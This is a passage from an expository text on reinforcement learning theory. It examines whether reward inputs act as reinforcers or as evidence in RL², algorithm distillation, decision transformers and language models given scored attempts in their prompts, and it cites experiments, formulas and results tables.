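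Even so, that doesn't make the cheese a secondary reinforcer, because in Rolls's theory the agent would also have to be able to learn a new action to get it. The Gold emoji may not have reached even the first stage. In the discussion of *How's it going?*, Han doubted that the trained model "likes" the emoji outside the maze, though the researchers had not tested this rigorously.

An experiment on received rewards therefore has to change the score while keeping the model's answer and the rest of its context the same. Otherwise, a response to the quality of the work, or to an object that once earned a reward, could be mistaken for a response to the reward.

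## Past rewards as inputs: recurrent learners and algorithm distillation

In 2016 two research groups published recurrent networks that receive their last reward as an input. A recurrent network processes one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state works as a memory, so rewards from many steps ago can affect the next action while the weights stay fixed.

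Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave their network the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag marking the end of an episode. The network kept its hidden state across several consecutive episodes of the same task, then started the next task with a cleared hidden state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward across all the episodes of a task. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this objective favors exploration even though it has no explicit term for it, because a network that identifies its task early can collect more reward later.

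On randomly generated slot machines, the trained network did about as well as algorithms people had designed for the task. With 5 arms and 10 pulls it collected 6.7 on average, compared with 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls it did worse than the Gittins index, collecting 438.9 compared with 463.7. When Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it caught up, so the network could carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

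Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, sent each reward to both the network and the algorithm that adjusted its weights. After training the network for 20,000 episodes on two-armed bandits, they fixed the weights and ran 300 more episodes. The network lost less reward to bad choices than two standard algorithms did, but more than the Gittins index did. When they removed the reward from its input, it performed at chance. This shows that the network used the reward, but it shows little else, because no player could find the better arm without learning the results of its pulls.

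Another of their experiments had eleven arms. One of the first ten, a different one in each episode, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payment identified the best arm, so 0.2 meant arm 2 and 0.7 meant arm 7. An episode lasted five pulls. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, for an expected 0.55, although a random pull among the other arms would have brought 1.4. It then pulled the best arm four times:

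0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55

Trying ordinary arms until one gave a reward of 5 would have earned only 11 on average. The network gave up some reward to get information, and a reward of 0.1 was just as informative as a reward of 1.

In a third task, each of two actions usually led to a different place, but a quarter of the time it led to the other action's usual place. One place gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the network chose action 1, landed in the place that action 2 usually led to, and got a reward there, it tended to switch to action 2. The reward made the action before it less likely, whereas a simple habit would have made it more likely. Neuroscientists usually interpret this pattern as planning, and it resembles action–outcome learning in Rolls's account. But Wang and colleagues note that other interpretations are possible. For example, the network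 might infer which place is more likely to give a reward and have a stored response for each case.

### The prefrontal cortex as a recurrent learner

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the brain works in a similar way. On this theory, the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it form a recurrent network, and dopamine carries prediction errors that slowly change its connections. Over many related tasks, this training turns the network into a second learner, which adapts to each new task through its activity alone.

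The theory requires information about recent rewards to reach the prefrontal network, but it doesn't require a special reward signal. Wang and colleagues say that anything closely correlated with reward would be enough, such as the taste of juice. Dopamine might carry this information in addition to its role in training.

They tested the dopamine idea in a simulation of an experiment on rats. One arm always gave a reward of 1, and the other, riskier arm gave 4 with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.125. The network received the prediction error as an input in place of the reward. When the researchers subtracted 4 from this input each time the risky arm gave a reward, the network chose that arm less often. When they added 1 each time the risky arm gave nothing, the network chose it more often. Rats had changed their choices in the same directions when experimenters blocked or triggered their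 dopamine. The network's weights were fixed, so its change in behavior can't have come from learning in the weights. The simulation changed the signal without changing the actual reward, so it is good evidence that the signal meets the second test of a reinforcer, that later actions change because of it.

Later experiments on mice support the theory's main division but not the extra role for dopamine. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues trained mice to choose between two spouts whose chances of giving water switched without warning. In one group, they used light to block a protein that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex need to strengthen their connections. Over 30 sessions, these mice were slower to learn to base their choices on recent rewards. Blocking the protein in mice that were already experts did not stop them from learning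 from one trial to the next, but switching off the whole region impaired their choices. Rolls associates this region with value, at least in primates.

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) gave mice a version of the two-place task. Rewards strongly affected the mice's next choices, but activating or inhibiting their dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived did not. In that task, the mice evidently didn't learn about the reward through dopamine, and could have learned about it from the water itself.

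### Algorithm distillation

In the 2016 systems, the reward was an input to the network and also scaled the changes to its weights. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, kept only the input. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks, and save every observation, action and reward from its first attempts to its last.
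2. Train a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from a stretch of this history that covers several episodes.
3. Fix the transformer's weights.
4. Start it on a new task with an empty context, which fills up with its own observations, actions and rewards.

Early in a history the correct prediction is usually a poor action, and later it is a better one. To predict well throughout, the transformer has to work out from the context what the algorithm has learned so far and how it will improve next. Training reduces this loss:

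L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log Pθ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The sums run over tasks n and steps t. Here aₜ is the action the algorithm took, oₜ is the current observation, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. A step adds 0.22 to the loss if the transformer gave the algorithm's action a probability of 0.8, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. The reward appears only in the history that the transformer predicts from, whereas in Williams's update it appears only as a multiplier.

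Laskin and colleagues chose environments where the observations don't reveal the task, so that the agent has to find it out from the rewards.

| Environment | What the agent must find | Reward | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Bandit | The best of 10 arms | The arm's payment | 100 pulls in all |
| Dark Room | An invisible square on a 9 × 9 grid | 1 for each step on the square | 20 |
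| Dark Room (Hard) | An invisible square on a 17 × 17 grid | 1, once | 20 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | 1 for each | 50 |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D pool, from images | 1 on reaching it | 50 |

They collected 2,000 learning histories for the grid environments and 4,000 for the Watermaze. The frozen transformer improved by trial and error in all of them. In the grid environments, its final performance matched that of RL², which had trained in the environment for a billion steps, and in the Watermaze it came within 13%. The training tasks had to be varied. In Key-to-Door, which has 6,561 possible tasks, transformers trained on 18 or fewer didn't improve at all on new ones, and the best had trained on 1,212 or more. The context also had to cover between two and four episodes for near-optimal learning.

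The most important comparison is with "expert distillation", in which Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer on the same kind of input, including rewards, but took the data only from algorithms that had finished learning. This transformer failed to improve in most environments. Experts go straight to the goal, so their histories contain no searching, and the transformer saw no examples of what to do when the reward stays at 0. Both transformers received rewards, but only the algorithm distillation data showed how to respond to them.

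The distilled transformer also needed fewer episodes to learn a task than the algorithm it copied. Its training data can explain this without any appeal to a drive for reward. In one version, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each history, so the transformer learned to copy an agent that seemed to improve ten times as fast. Its final performance was slightly below the original algorithm's, as one might expect from a copy.

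### Later systems

Algorithm distillation required training thousands of agents to supply the histories, and the resulting ability to learn in context could fade if training went on too long. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, added a layer that searches the context for earlier occurrences of the same short sequence. In the Key-to-Door environment, this cut the data needed by a factor of up to 27.

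For tasks with images, the learning histories came from a program that did no learning. The program already had the target's location but made some random moves, and made fewer of them as the history went on. Its moves didn't depend on the rewards. A transformer trained on these histories still got better at new tasks, so the method doesn't need histories from an agent that was learning from reward.

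Attention is also slow with long contexts, since doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent design whose computation grows in proportion to length. They tested it on four simulated robots, including a four-legged one that had to discover which direction to run in. Mamba beat a transformer of the same size on all four, though narrowly on two. Harder tasks seemed to need longer contexts. Training changed very little, except that the loss was now the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The reward was still only an input.

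In the terms of the 2025 survey by Moeini and colleagues, algorithm distillation is supervised pretraining and RL² is reinforcement pretraining. Research on both approaches has continued, and by 2026 there was a survey of work on tasks that change while the agent is learning them, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*.

### Reward as evidence

A small calculation shows how a network could make good use of a reward without valuing it. Suppose a slot machine is one of two types. In task A, arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.9 and arm 2 with probability 0.1. In task B the probabilities are reversed. Wang and colleagues used exactly these machines in their 2016 experiments, as the easiest set. The two types are equally common, so the belief in A starts at 0.5. After one win on arm 1, Bayes' rule gives:

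P(A | win on arm 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A second win on arm 1 would raise the belief to about 0.99, while a loss would return it to 0.5.

If the first pull is of arm 2 and gives a reward of 0, the belief in task A also rises to 0.9, because this outcome has probability 0.9 under task A and 0.1 under task B. A reward of 1 from arm 1 and a reward of 0 from arm 2 are therefore equivalent as evidence. As reinforcement they would be opposites, a reward obtained and a reward missed. Williams's update, without a baseline, changes the policy after the first and leaves it unchanged after the second.

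The decision-pretrained transformer, introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2023, fits this account closely. It receives a record of actions and rewards and learns to predict the best action for the task, rather than a learning algorithm's next action. The training data must therefore include the best actions, as Zisman and colleagues point out. In the example, arm 1 is the best arm in 90% of the cases where the record is "arm 1, reward 1", so the loss is lowest when the transformer gives arm 1 a probability of 0.9.

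Choosing with those probabilities amounts to posterior sampling, an older method that Duan and colleagues used for comparison. This method draws one task at random according to the current beliefs and then acts as if that task were the real one. Lee and colleagues proved that their transformer does the same under idealized conditions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines how closely trained networks follow the method in practice.

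The same record would lead to different choices under the other training methods, even though the rewards in it mean the same thing in each case. A transformer that perfectly copied a learner using Williams's rule with a step size of 1 would pull arm 1 with probability 0.62, as the learner would. An ideal network of the RL² type would pull it every time. Its next pull would have an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with about 0.76 under posterior sampling.

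Animals use rewards as evidence too. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, mice looked for water at two ports, only one of which worked at a time. A single reward proved that the mouse was at the right port, however many rewards had come before it. In the first three days of training, mice that had collected more rewards tolerated more failures before leaving. By days 10 to 12 this effect had weakened, as expected if the mice had learned to track which port was working. But the mice also wanted the water, so using a reward as evidence does not rule out wanting it. The calculation therefore shows only that a network could use rewards as evidence without wanting them.

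### Replacing the reward with a word

Suppose the word "tulip" replaces the reward 1 and "brick" replaces the reward 0 in every learning history. Algorithm distillation works as before. Seeing "tulip" after a pull of arm 1 still raises the belief in task A to 0.9, the recorded actions are the same, and a transformer that learns the new code can reach the same loss. The transformer needs only a reliable relation between the symbol and the actions that follow.

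Numbers have one advantage over words, which is that they are ordered. A network that has received rewards of 1 and 5 might respond sensibly to a 3, but it couldn't interpret a new word. The network in the eleven-armed experiment didn't need this ordering, though. To make learning easier, Wang and colleagues gave it each reward amount as a separate on-off signal, so its input didn't show that 5 is more than 1.

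The substitution doesn't by itself rule out that the reward is a reinforcer. Money is also an arbitrary symbol, and it is a secondary reinforcer. The substitution shows that nothing about the symbol itself makes it worth having, but training may still have associated it with something that is worth having.

### Copying an agent that seeks low rewards

Laskin and colleagues write that any reinforcement learning algorithm can be distilled. Their three example algorithms all learn to get high rewards, but one could also record an agent that learns to get low ones. On the slot machine, it would gradually settle on the arm that gives the least reward. A transformer trained on its histories would have the same loss function and the same kind of input, including rewards, as one trained on the histories of a reward-seeking agent.

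After a win on arm 1, this transformer should also represent task A as likely, since the evidence is the same, but it would then favor arm 2. If the agent used Williams's rule with the sign of the reward reversed, the probability of pulling arm 1 would fall to 0.38. In a new task, the frozen transformer would collect less and less reward as its context grew, which would count as good performance under its training objective.

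So a model can receive rewards and predict well from them without having high reward as its goal. In algorithm distillation, the preference for high reward comes from the agents in the recordings. Arguably, a copied goal is still a goal. Rolls's primary reinforcers come from genes, and we don't discount hunger because of its origin. By that reasoning, the transformer trained on the minimizer's recordings might also have a goal, namely low reward.

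It is unclear whether the transformer has acquired the recorded agents' goal of getting reward or only their behavior. The two would lead to different choices if the recorded agents were bad at getting reward. If those agents always overlooked one arm, a transformer that had acquired their goal might start using that arm once its context showed a large reward from it, while one that had acquired only their behavior would go on overlooking it. The failure of expert distillation looks more like copied behavior, since that transformer didn't search for rewards that its experts had always known how to find. But Laskin and colleagues' main model has not been tested in this way, and its improvement on new tasks fits either description.

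### What training by reinforcement adds

RL² differs because its training depends on whether rewards are high or low. The algorithm that adjusts the weights strengthens whatever uses of the reward input lead to more reward, so nobody has to demonstrate the right behavior. If "tulip" replaced the 1 in the input, the network would learn to choose arms that produce "tulip". If the training algorithm reversed the sign of its own copy of the reward while the input stayed the same, the network would learn to avoid those arms.

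The same distinction exists within the neural network model that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues fitted to their mice. One part, representing the cortex, learned to track the state of the task by predicting observations. Another, representing the basal ganglia, learned from prediction errors which states and actions were valuable. An algorithm distillation model has something like the first part, but its preferences come from the recordings it was trained on, whereas an RL² network's come from its own rewards.

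That brings RL² closer to Rolls's account, but Turner's warning about what the update strengthens still applies. In Laskin and colleagues' bandit experiment, for example, the reward was usually under an odd-numbered arm during training and under an even-numbered one in the test. The distilled transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, while RL² did worse. RL² had probably learned to favor odd-numbered arms as well as to follow its rewards, much as the maze agent had learned to go to the top-right corner.

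During training, an RL² network receives its reward as an input, and the same number scales its weight updates. If the two numbers differed, the network would learn to maximize the one that scales the updates and would use the input as evidence about it. Once the weights are fixed, only the input remains, and the network keeps choosing whatever makes it high. Similarly, animals presumably evolved to like sweetness because it signals energy, yet people enjoy sweeteners that contain none. If sweetness is still a genuine reinforcer, the origin of the network's preference is no reason to deny that its reward input is one too.

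The test of current worth is harder for the frozen network to pass, because a payment of 1 is worth the same in every episode of the slot-machine tasks, so the network has no chance to learn that a payment can lose its value. A researcher could change this by having one arm produce the word "pellet" and the other "juice", and by announcing what each is worth at the start of each training episode. The frozen network would then receive an announcement partway through an episode that pellets are now worth 0. If it switched away from the pellet arm without pulling it again, it would behave like the rat that has eaten its fill, although it would have needed long training with changing values to do so.

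## Target returns as inputs: decision transformers

A decision transformer receives a number for rewards it has yet to earn, while algorithm distillation models receive rewards they have already earned. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Decision Transformer* for offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones.

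Many of the recorded attempts may be poor, but the method can still use them as examples of how to get a low score.

### From recorded returns to requested ones

Suppose a recorded game lasted three moves and gave rewards of 2, 0 and 3. The return-to-go at each move is the sum of the rewards from that move to the end, so the returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The player couldn't have known these numbers during the game, but anyone can calculate them from the finished recording. The transformer then receives this sequence:

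R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, R̂₃, s₃, a₃

Here R̂ is the return-to-go, s is the state of the game and a is the action. The transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it, so it predicts the first action from the number 5 and the opening state. As in algorithm distillation, the loss measures how far the prediction is from the recorded action, and no reward scales the update.

When the trained model plays, there is no finished recording, so the user picks a target return. Software then subtracts each reward as it arrives. With a target of 6, a game might go like this:

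| Move | Return-to-go the network receives | Reward for its action | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the second move had earned nothing, the network would have received a 4 again at the third move. The last subtraction happens after the last action, so the network never receives the number showing that the target was met.

A decision transformer can do much better than most of the recordings it was trained on. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first of three rooms to earn a reward at a door in the third. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. A decision transformer trained on 10,000 random episodes succeeded 94.6% of the time, but a model that copied only the successful episodes reached 95.1%. On a set of simulated robot tasks, copying the best 10% of the data also did about as well as the decision transformer. The poor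 recordings were more useful when data was scarce. In the Atari game Breakout, the decision transformer scored 267.5, and the best copying method scored 138.9.

The transformer isn't essential either. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a plain two-layer network that received only the current state and a target return. On simulated running and hopping robots, it averaged 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the decision transformer, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert 100. The current state alone won't be enough everywhere, since the decision transformer's score on Breakout fell to 73.9 when Chen and colleagues cut its context to a single step.

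### Consequence, command or description

A number in a network's input might be a consequence of something the network did, as a food pellet is a consequence of pressing a lever. It might instead be a command, like an order to fetch six apples, or a description of an outcome.

During training, the return-to-go is an accurate description of how the rest of the recording turned out. In use, the target is set before the first action, so it can't be a result of what the model does. The user means it as a command, but the network has only learned which actions go with which returns. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) explain in *You Can't Count on Luck* that such a model in effect assumes the requested outcome will happen and predicts the action that usually comes next.

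The description can also be something other than reward, such as a destination. Emmons and colleagues also trained networks to guide a four-legged robot through mazes. Networks given the destination did better than networks given a target return, with average scores of 53.5 and 25.6.

A user can request poor performance by setting a low target. Chen and colleagues give the example of entering 1 for success or 0 for failure. Low returns can be useful. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) suggests using low targets to create weak video game opponents for beginners, or to make an animated figure walk when a high target would make it run.

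The model therefore has no built-in tendency to maximize reward. When it performs well, that is largely because the user set a high target. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that users generally set the first target above the highest possible return. An RL² network, by contrast, keeps choosing actions that make its reward input high without being given a target.

### How closely results follow requests

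When Chen and colleagues varied the target return, the achieved return rose and fell with it on every task. In Pong and on two of the simulated robots, the two matched almost exactly. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the model could exceed the best return in its training data when given a higher target.

Later tests were less favorable. Emmons and colleagues trained their plain network on recordings of a walking robot, some from an expert policy and some from a mediocre one. When asked for a return of 100, the network achieved about 70, and when asked for 110, it achieved about 105. It could imitate either group of recordings but could not perform at a level between them.

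Tanaka and colleagues measured the gap between the requested and achieved returns, on a scale where the lowest request was 0 and the highest was 100. Across 12 sets of robot data, the decision transformer missed by 19.5 on average. In one of these models, they found that attention went mostly to the states and hardly at all to the returns-to-go, so very little information about the target reached the action. They built a version with a separate attention step that covers only the returns-to-go, which reduced the average gap to 10.8.

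Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found a smaller benefit from that design. On their measure, error averaged 21.4 for the original decision transformer and 18.6 for Tanaka and colleagues' version. The newer design did worse on one dataset from HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. The range of target returns may explain part of the disagreement, because Tanaka and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of the returns in the data, whereas Yang and Zhang tested the full range for each robot.

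Yang and Zhang's own model reduced the error to 9.0. They trained a second network to estimate the value of each action. During training, they penalized the model if a higher target led it to an action with a lower estimated value, or if a lower target led it to an action with a higher one. The model ran faster when given a higher target and more cautiously when given a lower one.

Some other variants train the policy directly towards actions with high estimated value. They earn high returns but match the target return poorly, with average errors of 34.2 and 32.8, because they tend to aim for the maximum return whatever the target. These models come closer to having a standing preference for reward, but that preference comes from the value training, not from the target return in their input.

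### The luck problem

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 5, while action B gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The recordings contain each action equally often. What will a model trained on them do if the user asks for a return of 10?

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the answer for an ideal model with unlimited data:

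π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the requested return and β(a | s) is how often the recorded player chose action a in state s. The target shifts the recorded behavior towards actions that have led to that return. (*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same rule with a list of returns, one for each objective.) In the example, a return of 10 follows 10% of the B actions and none of the A actions, so it occurs in 5% of the recordings:

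A: 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0

B: 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1

The model always chooses B and earns 1 on average. If the user had asked for 5, it would have chosen A and earned 5. B fails in nine of every ten recorded tries, but those tries are labeled 0, so they don't make the model less likely to choose B when the target is 10.

One could defend the model by saying it did as it was told. Only B yields 10, so an agent that needed exactly 10 would choose B too. On this view, the mistake was to ask for 10 when the user wanted as much as possible.

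Another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples is harder to defend. With suitable numbers it becomes the slot machine from the last section, where arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.9 and arm 2 with probability 0.1. Suppose the recorded player pulled arm 1 only 10% of the time. If the user asks for 1, the probability of pulling arm 1 is:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

An agent trying to get a payment of 1 would always pull arm 1 and succeed 90% of the time. The model pulls each arm half the time and succeeds only 50% of the time. Asking for 0, the only other possible return, makes a payment of 1 even less likely. The recorded player's habits don't affect which arm pays better, but they influence the model's choice as much as the payments do. This is a strong reason to doubt that the target works as a goal, even though it controls the action.

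Extra data of the same kind doesn't help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. Paster and colleagues tested a gambling game in which a safe action always gave a reward of 1 and the two other actions gave random rewards. Even with the target return that worked best, the decision transformer averaged about 0. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a return-conditioned model did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

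### When it works, and how to repair it

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the method succeeds under three conditions. The requested return must be common enough in the recordings, each action must have a nearly fixed result, and the target must fall by each reward received. They scale rewards to between 0 and 1. Let α be the probability of the requested return, ε the largest probability that an action's result differs from its usual one, and H the number of steps. The average return then falls short of the target by at most:

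ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If there is no chance involved, ε is 0 and so is the shortfall. In the example with A and B, α is 0.05. B's usual result is 0, and it differs from that one time in ten, so ε is 0.1:

0.1 × (1/0.05 + 2) × 1² = 2.2

The highest possible return on this scale is 1, so a limit of 2.2 guarantees nothing. The actual shortfall is 0.9.

Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, good returns may be too rare in the data to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of an episode. A related difficulty is stitching, which means combining parts of different recordings. Suppose that in one recording someone goes from home to the station and misses the train, and in another someone goes from the office to the station and catches it. Only together do the recordings show how to get from home onto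 the train. Methods that estimate the value of being at the station can join the first part of one recording to the second part of the other, but return-conditioned models in general can't. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central limitation of decision transformers.

Paster and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned model can reliably achieve a goal only if the goal is independent of chance, meaning that knowing an episode reached the goal doesn't change the probabilities of how the environment behaved. A return of 10 fails this condition because B always yields a reward in the episodes that earned 10, but only one time in ten overall.

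Their fix, called ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups and labels each recording with its group's average return instead of its own. One network does the sorting. A second network is trained to predict from the groups what the environment will do next. The first is trained to make the groups useless for that prediction but still informative about the agent's own actions. In the example, all the B recordings get the label 1, whether their own return was 10 or 0, and all the A recordings get the label 5. The highest target return that makes sense is now 5, and the model responds to it with A.

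ESPER earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling game. In the game 2048, it raised the best success rate from 57% to 81%. It needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary with the grouping it produces.

The new labels resemble the expected values in Rolls's account, unlike the return from a single lucky episode. An animal that valued B by its average payment would compare 1 with 5 and take A.

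### Are the past rewards redundant?

Because software subtracts each reward from the target, the returns-to-go also record past rewards. In the three-move game, the network received 6, 4 and 1, and the differences show that it had earned rewards of 2 and then 3.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that the network needs the latest return-to-go, because it concerns future rewards, but not the earlier ones. Those add only the rewards already received, which can't improve the next action if the network also has its past observations and actions.

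The argument assumes that rewards give an agent no information beyond what its actions and observations provide. An agent that can't observe everything about its environment can keep a belief state, a probability for each situation it might be in, and the standard theory updates these probabilities from actions and observations alone. The assumption is reasonable for a running robot, whose position and speed appear in its observations, but false for an unfamiliar slot machine, where only the payments show which arm is better. The result therefore doesn't carry over to tasks in which reward is evidence about the task, such as those used for algorithm distillation.

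To test the idea, Wang and colleagues removed the returns-to-go from the transformer's input and used only the latest one to adjust its output. The new model clearly beat the original on running and hopping robots. But when they kept the original design and just blocked the older returns-to-go, performance improved only slightly. Most of the gain must have come from the new way of supplying the target, so the experiment only weakly supports the argument about redundancy.

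The same group, Wang and colleagues, qualified the claim a few months later in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*. They accept that past rewards can supply information missing from the state, for example when a sudden change in reward marks an important event. On difficult tasks with a simulated hand, they generally got their best results from a version that used the returns-to-go from the whole context.

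### Does a falling target register reward?

This suggests an objection to treating the target as a command. A command stays the same until somebody changes it, but the return-to-go falls whenever the model earns a reward. Perhaps the model does receive its rewards, as decreases in the return-to-go.

The falling return-to-go contains information about the rewards received, but the model can evidently do without most of it. Chen and colleagues ran a version of the one-legged Hopper tasks that gave the whole return at the last step, so the return-to-go stayed the same throughout the episode and no reward could reach the network before its final action. Scores on the three datasets fell from 107.6 to 107.3, from 67.6 to 60.7 and from 82.7 to 78.5.

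Tanaka and colleagues tracked the return-to-go during episodes with a four-legged robot. With the original decision transformer, the return-to-go fell at a nearly constant rate and went far below zero for every target, so the model kept collecting reward long after reaching the target. With their own version, the decline slowed as the return-to-go approached zero. In that model, earlier rewards do seem to change later actions.

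But the change can go the opposite way from reinforcement. Take the same slot machine, and suppose the recorded player chose its arms at random. The model has two pulls and a target of 1. If its first pull, of arm 1, pays nothing, the remaining target is still 1, and the formula gives arm 1 a probability of 0.9 on the second pull. If the first pull pays 1, the remaining target is 0, and the probability of arm 1 becomes:

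0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

A reward from arm 1 has made the model much less likely to pull arm 1 again, because the model has now reached its target return. Williams's update would have made another pull more likely.

### The target and the five tests

The network that acts receives the target as an input, whereas it never receives a reward used only in training. But a reinforcer has to change later actions because it followed an earlier one, and the opening target comes before any action. The remaining target does depend on earlier actions, though its effect on later ones looks more like bookkeeping than reinforcement.

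None of these experiments shows that a model represents a high target as good. In training, 0 and 10 are both labels for recordings, so the model only needs to represent which number is larger.

Changing the target can change the behavior at once. This resembles passing the devaluation test, except that in the test the outcome becomes worth less to the rat, while here the user has only made a different request. With a low target, the model may even work towards a bad result. Paster and colleagues' agent, for example, could lose at Connect Four as reliably as it could win.

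A fairer devaluation test would be to keep the target at 6, announce that points from one source no longer count, and check whether the model stops collecting them. An ordinary decision transformer would probably fail because, like Balleine's well-fed rats, it would lack the relevant experience. It could not have learned from its recordings what the announcement meant.

Success or failure also has little chance to put the model into a state that affects its other behavior, because the final result comes after the model's last action, and in Chen and colleagues' procedure the next episode starts with a new context.

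Like a goal, and unlike a past reward, the target return specifies an outcome before the agent acts. But in Rolls's theory, the animal also values that outcome and can learn a new action to get it. With a decision transformer, the user sets the target, and the model learns its actions from recordings.

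## Whether language models learn from scores written in their prompts

A general-purpose language model can receive rewards without the special training that algorithm distillation models and decision transformers need. Software adds the model's past attempts to the prompt, each with its score, and then has the model try again.

The example below simplifies part of a prompt that Song and colleagues used. The task is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once.

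```
Numbers: 4, 9, 10, 13
9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13 and 19.   Reward: 3
19 − 13 = 6, leaving 4 and 6.        Reward: 3
6 + 4 = 10.                          Reward: 0
```

A score of 3 means the remaining numbers can certainly still make 24, and 0 means they can't. The scores show that the first two steps were fine and the attempt went wrong at the last one, where multiplying 6 by 4 would have solved the problem.

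A model that uses the scores should keep the first two steps and change the third. But a model could also make that change without using the scores, by recalculating 6 times 4 as 24. A better next attempt is therefore only weak evidence, on its own, that the reward had an effect.

### Early experiments

*Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2023) used Codex, a language model for program code, to predict what would happen in small games. The prompt contained records of past moves, with rewards written as lines of Python. For each possible action, Codex predicted the reward, the next situation and its own next action, and continued until the imagined game ended. Separate software then added up the predicted rewards, giving later ones less weight, and chose the action with the highest total.

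The method quickly found good policies in six toy tasks, including a three-by-three maze and a game of catching a falling ball. Of the five models tested, only the largest version of Codex learned consistently. The language model used rewards as evidence for its predictions, while the preference for high reward was in the software, which picked the action with the highest predicted total. If the software had picked the lowest total, it would have used the same model's predictions to get low rewards.

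In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) let the model choose its own answers. In one task, Banking77, the model sorted customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories. After each answer, they added a sentence to the prompt saying whether the answer was correct, but they never gave the right category.

The simplest version kept every past answer in the prompt and didn't learn effectively. Keeping only the correct answers worked much better. A "stochastic" version also worked much better. It included a random tenth of the correct answers each time, so that the prompt kept changing and the model tried more categories. With this version, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Banking77 rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Accuracy often dropped suddenly during learning, but it usually recovered.

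Wrong answers are hard to learn from partly because they carry little information. Each one still leaves 76 possible categories, whereas a correct answer identifies the right one.

When Monea and colleagues removed or reversed the feedback, the models were barely more accurate than with an empty prompt. This shows that the gains depended on the reward, but in the best versions much of its effect came through software that removed the failures before the model could read them. A model that receives only successes can treat them as worked examples. With the stochastic method, models also learned, though less well, when the prompt included both successes and failures. This is better evidence that they used the reward, because they had to read the feedback to tell successes from failures.

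### Attempts, scores and instructions

Song and colleagues tested whether language models could learn from scores alone on harder and more varied tasks. In each round, the prompt contained as many scored attempts as would fit and an instruction on how to use them.

The method uses two basic instructions: to explore, by giving an answer completely different from all the earlier ones, and to exploit, by giving an answer that will earn a higher reward. One version alternates between them, while another lets the model choose in each round.

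In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 both played and, under a separate prompt, gave the scores, so it received no outside information about the answer. Such scores can still help if judging a step is easier than finding a good one. Checking whether 4 and 6 can make 24 is easy, but choosing a good first step requires looking several steps ahead.

They compared the method with three others. Best-of-N makes many independent attempts and keeps the best one. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own answer in words and revises it, and in Reflexion it writes a reflection on the scored attempt before trying again.

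| Method | Game of 24: problems solved | ScienceWorld: average return |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Scores, model chooses instruction | 84% | 87 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

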